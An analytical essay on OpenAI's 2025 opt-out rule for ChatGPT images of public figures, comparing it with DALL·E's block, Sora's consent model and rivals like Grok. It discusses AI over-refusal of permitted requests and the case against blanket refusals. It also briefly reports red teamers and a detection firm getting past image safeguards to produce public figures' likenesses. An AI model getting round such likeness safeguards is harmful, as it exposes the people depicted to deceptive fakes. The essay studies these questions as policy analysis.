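# OpenAI's 2025 decision to let ChatGPT draw public figures unless they opt out

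## What the rule was before March 2025 and what replaced it

Until March 2025, OpenAI tried to keep ChatGPT from producing any picture of a public figure. On 25 March 2025, it released a new image generator as part of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and began letting ChatGPT draw adult public figures unless they asked OpenAI to stop. These pictures were subject to the same limits on sexual, violent and hateful content as pictures of anyone else.

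Under this opt-out, the system may depict a person until that person asks it to stop, whereas an opt-in would require the person's agreement first. OpenAI gave no formal definition of a public figure when it announced the change. The working meaning is a person well known enough that the model can draw a likeness from the name alone, which depends on what the model has learned and may not match the ordinary idea of fame. A county official holds public office, but if the model has seen few photographs of her, it will probably draw a stranger's face when given her name.

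### How DALL·E kept public figures out

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's pictures came from DALL·E, a separate series of image models. A user typed a request, the language model GPT-4 expanded it into a detailed prompt, and DALL·E 3 turned the prompt into an image. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the safeguards in this process. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

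OpenAI had first tested an early version with a small group of users. In more than 100,000 requests, it found about 3,500 images of public figures, under 2.6% of the total. Some came from prompts that named nobody, such as "a famous pop-star". So OpenAI added several safeguards. ChatGPT could refuse the request, a blocklist caught particular names, GPT-4 removed the name when it rewrote the request, and a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) checked the finished picture for a famous face.

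The system card gives examples of rewritten prompts. A prompt for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a prompt for "a political leader" on the same beach, and LeBron James as a jockey became a professional basketball player as a jockey. Even with the name removed, the early model sometimes drew a public figure from the remaining description. Red teamers, the testers OpenAI asked to attack the system, also found that they could get a public figure's face by hinting at who it was.

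OpenAI then tested the finished system with 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, for images of public figures. None of the resulting images contained one, compared with 2.5% for the early version. It also ran 500 prompts from the user trial that had seemed likely to produce public figures, though the requests were less direct. About 0.7% of these produced one. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image side of the system refused another 29.0%, and the rest, a little over a third, produced images without one.

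These results are good for a block, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and the samples are small. Even if all 500 synthetic prompts had yielded an image, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The results also don't measure whether the requests were harmless. The DALL·E rule was in effect a blanket refusal, which declines every request of a kind regardless of purpose, although the results show that many users got an anonymous substitute instead of a refusal. Over-refusal means refusing something that the developer's own policy allows. Turning away a teacher who wanted Nelson Mandela on a worksheet was therefore correct under a policy that allowed no public figures, but would count as an error after March 2025.

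### The rule during the 2024 election

The block saw heavy use during the 2024 US presidential election. In a January post on that year's elections, OpenAI (2024) described the rule as declining requests for images of real people, including candidates. This was broader than the wording on its DALL·E 3 product page, which mentioned only requests for "a public figure by name".

On 8 November, three days after the vote, OpenAI estimated that in the month before Election Day ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests, or more than 8,000 a day, for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.

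The rule covered every picture of these politicians, so a cartoon of Biden eating ice cream and a fake photograph of Trump under arrest would each have added one to this figure. OpenAI put the number under the heading "Preventing deepfakes" but described the requests only as requests for images. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* went further and called them requests for "deepfake images", a deepfake being a realistic fabrication that shows a real person. The estimate is decent evidence that many people wanted pictures of these politicians and that the block was stopping a lot of them, but it doesn't show how many requests were deceptive or how many got through.

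### What was new in GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 as a single model that could take in and produce text, sound and images, but did not release its image output until ten months later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which also contains the new rule, describes how this image output differs from DALL·E. Three of these differences matter for pictures of real people.

The first difference is in how the model makes an image. DALL·E is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. GPT-4o's generator is autoregressive, which means it builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, much as a language model writes a sentence. It is also part of the language model, whereas DALL·E was a separate program that the chatbot called. OpenAI calls this native image generation.

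DALL·E received only the prompt that GPT-4 passed to it, so removing a name from the prompt removed most of the information about who the person was. GPT-4o can also use the earlier conversation, any images in it, and what it learned about the person in training. A request for "a political leader on a beach" presumably still identifies Kim Jong-un if the previous ten messages were about him. The user can also ask for corrections, so a likeness that is slightly off at first can improve in later attempts.

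Dropping the block on public figures was a policy decision, and the new design did not require it. OpenAI's addendum still described a step at which the chat model calls an image tool, with checks before and after it, and the company could have kept blocking names there. It did something similar for artists by adding a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, which it called a conservative approach. So at launch, ChatGPT could refuse a request because it named a living painter, but would not refuse one because it named a living senator.

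The second difference is photorealism, which lets an image pass for a photograph. DALL·E 3 could sometimes produce such images, and its red teamers had found that asking for grainy security-camera footage made invented scenes more believable. But OpenAI now advertised the ability. Its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), includes a paparazzi-style picture of Karl Marx hurrying through the Mall of America car park with bags full of luxury shopping. Marx died in 1883, so nobody will take that for news, but the same prompt with a living politician's name and a more plausible errand could produce an image that people would believe. From the start, OpenAI embedded C2PA metadata in every image file to identify the picture as AI-made.

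The third is the editing of uploaded photographs. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison uploaded a photograph of himself and asked the model to turn it into a selfie with a bear. Willison (2025) reported in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that the model garbled the lettering on his T-shirt and gave him a second earphone, but the man in the picture was clearly him. The model does not need to know who is in an uploaded photograph, so users can make images of private people too. Uploads also weaken any rule based on names, because a user who cannot get a politician by name can upload a press photograph of her.

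### The rule of 25 March 2025

In the addendum's "Public Figures" section, OpenAI says the model can in many instances depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. It writes that at launch it is "not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures" and is instead applying the safeguards it already uses when someone edits an uploaded, realistic photograph of a person.

Among those safeguards, OpenAI seeks to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors. A non-photorealistic drawing of a teenage singer falls outside this clause, but the other rules still apply to it. OpenAI also seeks to block material that breaks its policies on violence, hateful imagery, instructions for illicit activities, erotic content "and other areas".

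Some of these general policies depend on context. According to the addendum, OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic or fictional images but tries to prevent graphic photorealistic violence in some settings. It allows hateful symbols in critical or educational contexts. It is stricter about sexual content and has extra safeguards against non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person, real or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. In the launch post, OpenAI also promised tighter restrictions when images of real people are part of the conversation, especially on nudity and graphic violence.

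The list does not include deception. A photorealistic picture of a candidate shaking hands with a gangster is not violent, hateful or erotic, and it gives no instructions for a crime. It may fall under the "other areas", and OpenAI's usage policies still apply, but the section has no clause about false events or elections. Five months earlier, OpenAI had described its block on politicians as protection against such pictures.

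OpenAI describes the opt-out in a single sentence, which says that public figures can opt out if they do not want the model to depict them. It does not explain there how to do so, how it would recognise a person who had opted out, or whether the opt-out covers uploaded images. In the second paragraph, OpenAI contrasts the new approach with DALL·E's, calls the new one "more fine-grained", and briefly justifies it by the value of educational, historical, satirical and political uses. It then promises to monitor how people use the capability and to adjust the policy if needed. OpenAI set no date for that review and did not say what finding would lead it to change the policy.

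Several ideas that people associate with the announcement are not in the addendum. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* described the change as an opt-out in place of "blanket restrictions", and took its account of the reasoning from an essay by Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI. One idea missing from the addendum is her view that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create. Another is The Decoder's suggestion, which may well be true, that looser rules at competitors such as Elon Musk's xAI might be putting commercial pressure on OpenAI to keep pace. Willison quoted the section in full and judged it much more permissive than the DALL·E policy, which is a fair reading. He also wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out.

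Willison also recorded that OpenAI released the new generator gradually, and that for a while some users were still getting DALL·E pictures with nothing on the screen to tell them so. OpenAI added a notice later. A refusal that a user reported in late March 2025 may therefore have resulted from the old rule.

### Later versions

OpenAI has replaced the image generator several times since. Neither its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) repeats the public-figures section or mentions the opt-out. In both, OpenAI writes that the core safeguards rest on the same foundations as the previous version's, which suggests but does not confirm that the rule carried over.

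- Autumn 2025: Sora 2, a video generator. OpenAI took a more cautious line here than it had with still images. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, access began with limited invitations, and the company restricted uploads of images that show a photorealistic person.
- 16 December 2025: Images 1.5, which developers know as GPT Image 1.5. In OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) the company promised edits that keep people's appearance consistent from one version of a picture to the next.
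- 21 April 2026: Images 2.0. OpenAI warned that its greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, political ones included, and added an invisible watermark to the metadata.
- 8 September 2026: Images 2.5, which is better at preserving the subject of a reference photograph. By then people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The watermark is now SynthID, a Google DeepMind system. This was the current version when the United States voted in the midterm elections of 3 November.
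- 4 November 2026: Images 2.6, which makes animated GIFs and, as ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reported, can keep a reference image so that the user need not upload it again.

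## Why OpenAI chose to allow public figures by default

Joanne Jang published the fullest defence of the new rule, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, two days after the launch. In it she described a shift from blanket refusals to "a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm". Only one paragraph of the essay is about public figures. The rest covers refusals in general, hate symbols, "offensive" requests and minors, so some of her arguments need adapting to apply to pictures of public figures.

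Towards the end she repeats her colleague Jason Kwon's remark that ships are safest in harbour and the safest model refuses everything, but neither ships nor models exist for that. Few people would defend such a model. The dispute is over whether OpenAI had good reasons to end one category of refusal.

### Creative freedom in the Model Spec

Jang was applying a principle that OpenAI had published six weeks earlier, on 12 February, in its Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. One of the three general principles in that version is "Maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" (OpenAI, 2025). Under this principle, the assistant is a tool that users should control as far as is safe and feasible. Another principle is to minimise harm, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two can conflict.

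OpenAI's accompanying post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), described "intellectual freedom" as people being able to explore, debate and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions. At the March launch, OpenAI spoke instead of "creative freedom", citing the Model Spec as its source and giving game development, historical exploration and education as examples. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the tool shouldn't make offensive things unless the user wanted them, in which case it should "within reason".

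The principle fits text better than pictures of people. Many of the Spec's examples concern ideas, such as telling a user what happened at Tiananmen Square or arguing on request that cities should ban buildings over three storeys. Refusing such a request frustrates the user and protects nobody in particular. A picture of a living politician affects someone who is outside the conversation and hasn't agreed to it. The Spec's rule about harm also covers people other than the user, so OpenAI had not overlooked them, but appealing to the user's freedom can't settle how much protection they should get.

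### An editorial cartoon under both rules

Political cartoons illustrate the case for the change most clearly. If a user asked for a newspaper cartoon of Emmanuel Macron as the captain of a ship built from unpaid bills, ChatGPT under the DALL·E rule would probably decline or replace his name with something like "a European president". Readers wouldn't recognize the resulting man in a suit as Macron, so the cartoon would be useless.

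Under the March 2025 rule, ChatGPT can pass Macron's name to the image model, which can draw a recognisable caricature. The model can also write legible amounts on the bills because OpenAI has improved how it renders text. The checks on sexual, violent and hateful content still apply. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation*, OpenAI draws the line at images that clearly praise an extremist agenda, so that test would decide whether the cartoonist can add a swastika to the captain's hat. Presumably, ChatGPT would allow a cartoon that accuses Macron of extremism but not one that praises him for it. If Macron has opted out, the cartoonist can't get a recognisable caricature of him, just as before the rule changed.

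In its addendum, OpenAI cited educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Satire and political comment benefit most because they need a particular, recognisable person. Education also benefits, though teachers can often find a real photograph. History may benefit less than the wording of the old rule suggests. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why does the image generating API with DALL-E3 censor and replace names?*, one user reported that ChatGPT would draw Albert Einstein even while OpenAI's API was still replacing names. This single anecdote suggests the block was looser for some long-dead figures than for election candidates.

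These uses usually don't need a picture that could pass for a photograph. Readers can tell that a cartoon isn't a photograph. A teacher explaining Charles de Gaulle's 1940 broadcast from London can use a drawing, and a realistic fake photograph would be a worse teaching aid because pupils might take it for a record of the event.

Photorealism sometimes helps satire. OpenAI's launch picture of Karl Marx would be much less funny as a pencil sketch. That picture is harmless because nobody could believe it's real, but the rule on public figures doesn't require realistic pictures to be obviously fake.

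In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, and the model should supply them. OpenAI explains that this isn't lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Someone who asks for a fake photograph of Macron being arrested has no such expectation either, but a stranger who sees the picture on social media may well have one. The argument from satire therefore supports allowing likenesses in general, and realistic ones where the scene is plainly absurd. Believable fake photographs need a separate defence, and neither Jang nor the addendum gives one.

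### Whether OpenAI's staff should decide

Jang's first reason for loosening the rules is that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create. As evidence, she says that after each launch people have found uses nobody on OpenAI's team had imagined, including some that seemed obvious in hindsight. If the people writing the rules can't foresee the good uses, they will ban some by accident.

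The argument persuaded at least one independent developer. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post with the same title as Jang's essay, Willison (2025) recalled that when only OpenAI had models worth using, it felt as though San Francisco's cultural values, which he says he relates to, were being pushed on the entire world. He thought the problem had eased by 2025 because many organisations could produce models, but he still found it reassuring that the leading lab was relaxing its approach.

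Taken literally, the principle conflicts with the rest of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI still decides what is hateful and what is erotic, and its Model Spec puts the rules on both at "platform" level, so neither users nor outside developers can override them. It also decided to refuse requests for the styles of living artists. During launch week, when a user complained that the new generator would draw sexy men but not sexy women, Altman replied that this was a bug and that OpenAI would fix it. He may have been right, but he was still deciding, as the chief executive of an AI company, what people could create.

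A narrower version is more defensible and fits Jang's examples better. In this version, staff should base refusals on likely harm to someone rather than on their own distaste. Jang writes that her team tried to work out whether its discomfort came from personal preference or from a risk of real harm. The model had earlier refused requests such as "make this person heavier", and refusing implied that being heavier was an insult. The new generator carried out requests of this kind when TechCrunch tried them.

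This still leaves staff to judge what counts as harm, which is hard with public figures. A realistic picture of a prime minister asleep in parliament is not hateful or sexual, but she might call it a damaging lie even if the user calls it a joke. Jang concedes that the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can blur, but she doesn't say who should draw them if OpenAI's employees shouldn't. OpenAI had begun to consult outsiders through pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, though it said these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Altman promised to respect the "very wide bounds" that society would eventually choose for AI, but OpenAI sets the bounds until then.

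### Small benefits and unseen losses

Jang says she and her colleagues often caught themselves asking whether people really need better memes when someone could use the same memes to offend or hurt. She thinks the question is badly framed because it requires small, everyday benefits to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. Nearly any picture of a politician would be hard to justify that way, since it amuses the user only for a moment and someone in a policy meeting can always imagine a version that could start a riot.

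This is a good objection to judging a whole category by its worst member, but it doesn't show how OpenAI should weigh the benefits against the harms. The user also gets the amusement while the person in the picture bears the risk, and adding up the benefits doesn't settle whether that is fair.

She also argues that people overlook what is lost by doing nothing. She mentions "invisible graveyards", a phrase she finds too morbid for the purpose. In debates about drug approval, it refers to patients who die because a regulator was slow to approve a treatment. These deaths cause less scandal than deaths from an approved drug because they have no obvious culprit. Similarly, journalists report on a fake photograph of a candidate but not on a cartoon that ChatGPT declined to draw.

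Jang is right about where attention goes, but her two arguments are in some tension. She asks readers not to give too much weight to hypothetical harms, and then to count benefits that nobody has imagined yet. Anyone who counts speculative benefits should also count speculative harms.

Some of the losses were also more visible than the phrase implies. ChatGPT's refusals leave records, and OpenAI had counted refused requests for images of five politicians before the 2024 election. It could have taken a random thousand refusals, checked how many were for cartoons, worksheets or birthday cards, and published the result. Jang offers no such figure. OpenAI did test how often the new system refuses permitted requests, but the addendum doesn't estimate what users lost under the old block on public figures.

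### Who is "important enough"

In the essay's only argument specifically about public figures, Jang writes that OpenAI wanted its policies to apply equally to everyone, regardless of status. The company did not want to judge who was "important enough" for protection, so it created an opt-out list to let anyone the models can depict decide for themselves.

She was describing a real weakness in the old system. DALL·E's safeguards included a blocklist of specific public figures, and somebody had to choose the names. The president of the United States obviously belongs on such a list, but the mayor of a middling city might not, nor might a woman who became briefly famous through a viral video. Such a woman has far fewer means of answering a fake picture than a president does, so protecting people according to their fame gives the most protection to those who may need it least.

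However, this argument supports any rule that treats everyone alike, not just an opt-out. OpenAI could also have required consent from everybody, or refused photorealistic pictures of every real person. Neither policy would require OpenAI to judge who is important, and both would protect people better than a list they have to discover and join. Jang doesn't explain why a rule that treats everyone equally should allow pictures by default, so the reason has to come from her other arguments, about users' freedom and what is lost when ChatGPT refuses.

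### More precise controls

Jang also says that OpenAI's "progress toward more precise technical levers" led it towards more permissive policies. This is probably her most important argument, because the others would have applied just as well in 2023. In a statement that TechCrunch quoted from earlier coverage, OpenAI also said that its technology was only now becoming good enough to handle sensitive subjects.

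Blocklists match names and face classifiers match faces, but neither detects what the person in the picture is doing. A company with only these tools can't block an image of the president giving a Nazi salute without also blocking one of him cutting a ribbon. For the 2025 release, OpenAI had trained a language model to reason directly from its written safety policies and check both the request and the finished image against them. If this works, OpenAI can block the first image and still allow the second.

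Jang gives no error rates to show how often this works, and she says her team was still improving its methods for catching misuse of hate symbols. Even better image checking would miss some deception, because nudity, gore and swastikas are visible in the picture, whereas deception often depends on what someone does with it afterwards. The same fake photograph of a senator could illustrate a lesson on disinformation or be presented as fact on the eve of an election. OpenAI makes the same point about spam and scams in the Model Spec, where it says they are hard to prevent through model behaviour because they concern "how content is used after it is generated". More precise controls therefore justify a narrower rule on sexual, violent and hateful pictures of public figures, but they do much less to justify one on political fakes, which were the reason OpenAI had given for the block in 2024.

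### Changing the rule after launch

Jang's last argument is that OpenAI can change the policy. She expects it to evolve, writing "when (not if!)", and says that updating it in response to feedback is the point of iterative deployment. This is OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and adjusting them as it learns how people use them. Altman similarly promised to observe how things went and listen to society.

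Revision helps people depicted later, but it does little for someone whose fake arrest has already spread online, because OpenAI can't recall copies that users have saved and reposted. The people harmed while OpenAI learns are also mostly not the people who enjoy the tool. As a defender could point out, this is true of nearly every new product, and a company that never releases anything learns very little. But OpenAI can also learn by starting with a strict rule and relaxing it, the approach it took with children in the same release. In the addendum, OpenAI barred users from editing uploaded photorealistic images of children at launch, which Jang calls playing it safe, and said it would evaluate whether it could safely allow such edits later.

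Iterative deployment is therefore compatible with either starting point. The choice depends on how bad and how lasting the early mistakes would be, and OpenAI evidently judged that mistakes about adult public figures would be tolerable. That may be correct for a cartoon of Macron, but it is harder to accept for a convincing fake of a candidate two days before a vote, when OpenAI could not revise its rules in time. Jang also introduces the promise to revise by saying that OpenAI hopes to find ways to "responsibly increase user freedom", which suggests that she expected most changes to loosen the rules further.

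### What rivals already allowed

Defenders of the change also argue that people could already get such pictures elsewhere, an argument Jang doesn't use. In August 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI let users of its chatbot Grok generate images and post them to X. *Elon Musk's AI photo tool is generating realistic, fake images of Trump*, a CNN report carried by CTV News, described how easily CNN's reporters obtained photorealistic pictures of politicians that could mislead voters. One user's Grok picture of Trump firing a rifle from the top of a truck drew nearly 400,000 views. Within days xAI appeared to have added some limits, and Grok began refusing to show candidates committing violence or next to hate symbols, though users found the restrictions inconsistent. According to The Decoder, Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images by the time of OpenAI's launch.

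One argument for allowing public figures by default is that ChatGPT adds little harm by drawing them if anyone who wants a fake image of Trump can already get one from Grok. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came close to this view in *Fun with GPT-4o Image Generation*. He accepted that deepfakes can hurt people, but wrote that several decent tools had been available for two years and the world had seen "minimal harm". He thought the opt-out rule "seems like the right compromise". OpenAI reasons similarly elsewhere in the Model Spec, where it lets the model translate or reformat sensitive text that the user supplies, partly because the user already has the text and many other tools could do this.

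There is little evidence that the added harm is small. Mowshowitz gives no data for his two years, and the existence of Grok doesn't show that people refused by ChatGPT went there. OpenAI's count from 2024 gives some reason to doubt that ChatGPT and Grok were interchangeable. In the month before the election, ChatGPT was still refusing thousands of requests a day for pictures of politicians, though Grok had already been drawing them for nearly two months. Some of those users surely went to Grok afterwards and others must have given up, but nobody has published the proportions.

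The number of people using ChatGPT also matters. In a short critique, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) repeated a claim that a million people had signed up to ChatGPT in one hour after the release, and argued that a more accessible, more powerful and less censored tool would worsen fears about deepfakes. The argument that people could already use Grok also weakens the case for the change. If Grok's existence makes the extra harm from ChatGPT small, it makes the extra benefit small too, since a satirist could have used Grok.

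Critics cite the same rivals as evidence of commercial or political motives. The Decoder suspected commercial pressure and also pointed to American politics. Leon Furze's *OpenAI Has Improved Its Image Gen* (2025) tied the looser guardrails to the US administration's "war on woke". TechCrunch noted that Republican congressman Jim Jordan had written to OpenAI and other companies that month about possible collusion with the Biden administration to censor AI content, and that Meta and X had relaxed their own policies. OpenAI had already denied that its content moderation changes were political, attributing them to a "long-held belief in giving users more control".

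The evidence about OpenAI's motives is circumstantial. The launch came shortly after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Mowshowitz treated the timing as deliberate, but competition over release dates doesn't explain the rule on public figures. In the Model Spec, OpenAI says that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive. This shows the company believes restrictions drive customers away, although the remark is about other firms that build on its models. OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That could favour loosening the rules under a Trump administration or keeping them tight to avoid a deepfake scandal.

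The timing is also inconclusive. OpenAI was already exploring looser rules on sexual content in its first Model Spec in May 2024, before Grok could draw anyone and before Trump returned to office. That fits its claim of a long-held belief. But OpenAI still presented the block on politicians as a safeguard in November 2024, then dropped it less than five months later.

Commercial pressure probably played some part, as it does in most product decisions, but no public document shows how much. Jang's arguments are no weaker if OpenAI was also responding to competition from xAI. The motive matters more for her promise to revise the policy, because a company that loosened a rule to keep up with its rivals will find it hard to tighten that rule while the rivals keep theirs unchanged.

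## The case for refusing, asking consent first, or allowing only drawings

The DALL·E block stopped many harmless pictures, but OpenAI didn't have to replace it with an opt-out. It could have kept refusing to draw politicians but drawn everyone else, asked people for consent first, or allowed drawings of public figures but refused anything that looks like a photograph. OpenAI has used a version of each rule. It refused all public figures on DALL·E, required consent from living people in its video app, Sora, and singled out photorealistic pictures in ChatGPT's rule for famous minors.

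### Refusing politicians

OpenAI itself argued for refusing in November 2024, when it wrote that its refusals to draw real people were "especially important in an elections context". In May 2024 it had endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill to ban deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video of federal candidates in political advertising. The March 2025 addendum doesn't explain what had changed since then.

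A refusal is also simpler to enforce. The system only has to recognise who is in the picture, while the newer rule also requires it to judge what the person is doing. Outsiders can check a refusal more easily, because a single picture of a candidate proves that it failed. In autumn 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six AI generators to show fifteen public figures at the scene of a protest. According to *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, ChatGPT drew about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. The result doesn't show whether the other half had opted out, whether a filter blocked the protest scene, or whether ChatGPT was inconsistent.

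Wrongly allowing an image can also do more harm than wrongly refusing one. A user who is refused a harmless cartoon just goes without it, but a believable fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe can keep circulating long after OpenAI has fixed the filter. Refusing also protects candidates who have never heard of the opt-out. In April 2025 Kieran Lindsay, a researcher at UTS, observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could.

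Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia professor who used to work in content moderation, worries even about AI videos that nobody is supposed to believe. While running for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo put out an advertisement that used AI to show him trading on the stock exchange and washing windows at a great height. Navaroli told CJR that such videos were "normalizing something that's going to be really bad when used in malicious ways". If she is right, even seemingly harmless pictures of politicians do some harm, which favours a broad refusal over a filter that catches only the obviously harmful ones. But the effect is hard to measure, and CJR noted that deepfakes hadn't played a large role in the 2024 election.

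Refusing to draw politicians would block the subjects satirists need most. A block limited to politicians would let ChatGPT draw actors and footballers but not the cartoon of Macron on his ship of unpaid bills. It would also stop politicians from using ChatGPT to depict themselves, as Cuomo did with software that may or may not have been ChatGPT, or each other. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, was posting AI videos of a cartoonishly oafish Vance a year after he signed a 2024 law against deceptive election content.

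Teachers would lose less if the refusal covered only serving politicians and registered candidates, because ChatGPT could then draw Nelson Mandela and Charles de Gaulle. Election authorities publish lists of candidates, so OpenAI wouldn't have to decide who was important. The company could also limit the refusal to the weeks before a vote, but political cartoons matter most in those weeks.

A refusal by one company may also achieve little if other companies' tools will make the same images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability* credited the 2024 block with showing commitment but judged its impact limited, since other generators had fewer restrictions and Donald Trump was using fake AI images in his own campaign. By October 2025 the alternatives were even easier to find. In the Tow Center's test, Grok drew everyone and Meta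 AI refused only Taylor Swift. Google's Gemini, until then among the strictest, had begun to produce realistic pictures of Biden and Trump.

The argument from lasting harm concerns pictures that people might believe, so it gives OpenAI little reason to refuse cartoons too.

### Asking for consent

Performers' objection to an opt-out is instead about consent. In October 2025, SAG-AFTRA president Sean Astin and executive director Duncan Crabtree-Ireland wrote to the actors' union's members that "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent." TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model* shows that they were responding to how OpenAI's new video generator handled copyrighted work. They also demanded affirmative consent for the use of a person's image, likeness and voice.

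Supporters of asking first argue that silence is poor evidence of agreement. A person who hasn't opted out may be happy for ChatGPT to draw her, or she may never have heard of the opt-out list. An opt-out also puts the work on her, and Crabtree-Ireland told NPR that rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material.

Actors also have money at stake, because they make a living from their faces and voices, and a convincing free copy could compete with them for work. In MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, the actress Chaley Rose said she would hate to have her image out there without her permission or control over the performance. United Talent Agency, which represents actors and directors, called the use of clients' likenesses without consent, credit or compensation "exploitation, not innovation".

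### How consent worked on Sora

OpenAI accepted much of this argument for video. When it released the Sora app on 30 September 2025, it let people create a "cameo", later renamed a "character", from their own appearance and voice. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the owner decided who could use the character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included it, even other people's drafts. OpenAI took measures to block depictions of public figures who hadn't created a character.

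Users soon wanted finer control than a yes-or-no choice. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming?* reports that Sam Altman was surprised that people might let others use their cameos but not want those cameos to say offensive things. OpenAI later offered a stricter setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

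Sora's block on depicting people who had not opted in was good but could be bypassed. In the Tow Center's test, Sora produced no video of a person unless the user tagged that person's cameo. But Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes with Sora within a day of its release.

Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, told his union that users had generated his face and voice too. On 20 October 2025 Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, UTA, Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement. In the text in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), they said OpenAI had required opt-in from the start and regretted the "unintentional generations". OpenAI strengthened its guardrails and, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works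 With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, committed to working with the union and the agencies to enforce the opt-in.

In the Cranston episode, a filter failed to enforce a rule, but the trouble over Martin Luther King Jr. came from the rule itself, which let users depict historical figures without anyone's consent. Michigan Public (2025) reported that within three weeks of the launch, fake videos of King stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and making racist remarks had spread across social media. Other users animated Princess Diana, Malcolm X and Robin Williams, whose daughter Zelda begged people to stop sending her the videos.

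On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would block depictions of King while the company strengthened its guardrails for historical figures. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but believed that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used". Other estates could also ask to opt out, whereas living people had to opt in before Sora could depict them.

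King's daughter Bernice, a lawyer and minister, rejected the appeal to free speech. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, quotes her as saying that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." She also pointed out that her father wasn't an elected official. Her objection is persuasive for a video of King shoplifting, but a rule that let families decide which jokes count as free speech would give the families of dictators the same power.

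### Whether the image rule gives people control

OpenAI's statement about King mentions public figures in general, and ChatGPT was drawing them without asking. The statement is compatible with that practice if its word "ultimately" means that a person can stop the drawings. Under the March 2025 rule, a senator can do this by opting out.

Control over *how* a likeness is used means more than being able to opt out. A Sora user could let friends put her in a comedy and still keep her character out of humiliating scenes. The image opt-out, as OpenAI described it, is all or nothing, so a senator can't allow cartoons of herself but refuse fake images of her being arrested. OpenAI's King statement also extended control to families, whereas the addendum offers the opt-out to public figures and doesn't mention estates. The image rule therefore fits the statement only if one reads "control" narrowly.

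When CJR asked about the difference, OpenAI pointed to the statement in its description of Sora that "hyperrealistic video and audio raises important concerns around likeness, misuse, and deception". It later wrote that it had made Sora's policies stricter than those for images because Sora's output was more realistic and added motion and sound. Altman also said video had felt "more different to images than people expected".

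Video and voice justify extra caution, and perhaps consent for performers, because a video can make a candidate appear to confess in her own voice and can imitate an actor's performance in a way that a still can't. But a still of a candidate in handcuffs can mislead people without motion or sound, and the argument from realism applies more strongly to ChatGPT as its pictures improve. These differences don't justify giving people no say before ChatGPT makes a photorealistic still of them.

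The strongest objection to requiring an opt-in is that it would let powerful people veto how others portray them. A president would presumably approve a heroic portrait and reject a mocking cartoon. Sora's setting against embarrassing situations is sensible for protecting a teenager's classmate but would be absurd for a head of government, since much political cartooning is meant to embarrass the government.

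Bernice King's remark suggests a compromise in which ChatGPT would need consent to draw performers and private people, but elected officials could not refuse. This would protect actors' livelihoods and leave room for political satire, but OpenAI would again have to sort people by status, which Joanne Jang said the company wanted to avoid. Fake photographs of candidates would also need a separate rule.

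Asking consent first is also awkward for teaching history, because dead figures such as Napoleon cannot consent and the living people who volunteer may not be the ones a teacher needs. Sora's most prominent volunteer was the boxer and influencer Jake Paul. Rosenberg writes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that Paul's cameo drew over a billion views in six days and that Paul then announced he was an investor in OpenAI.

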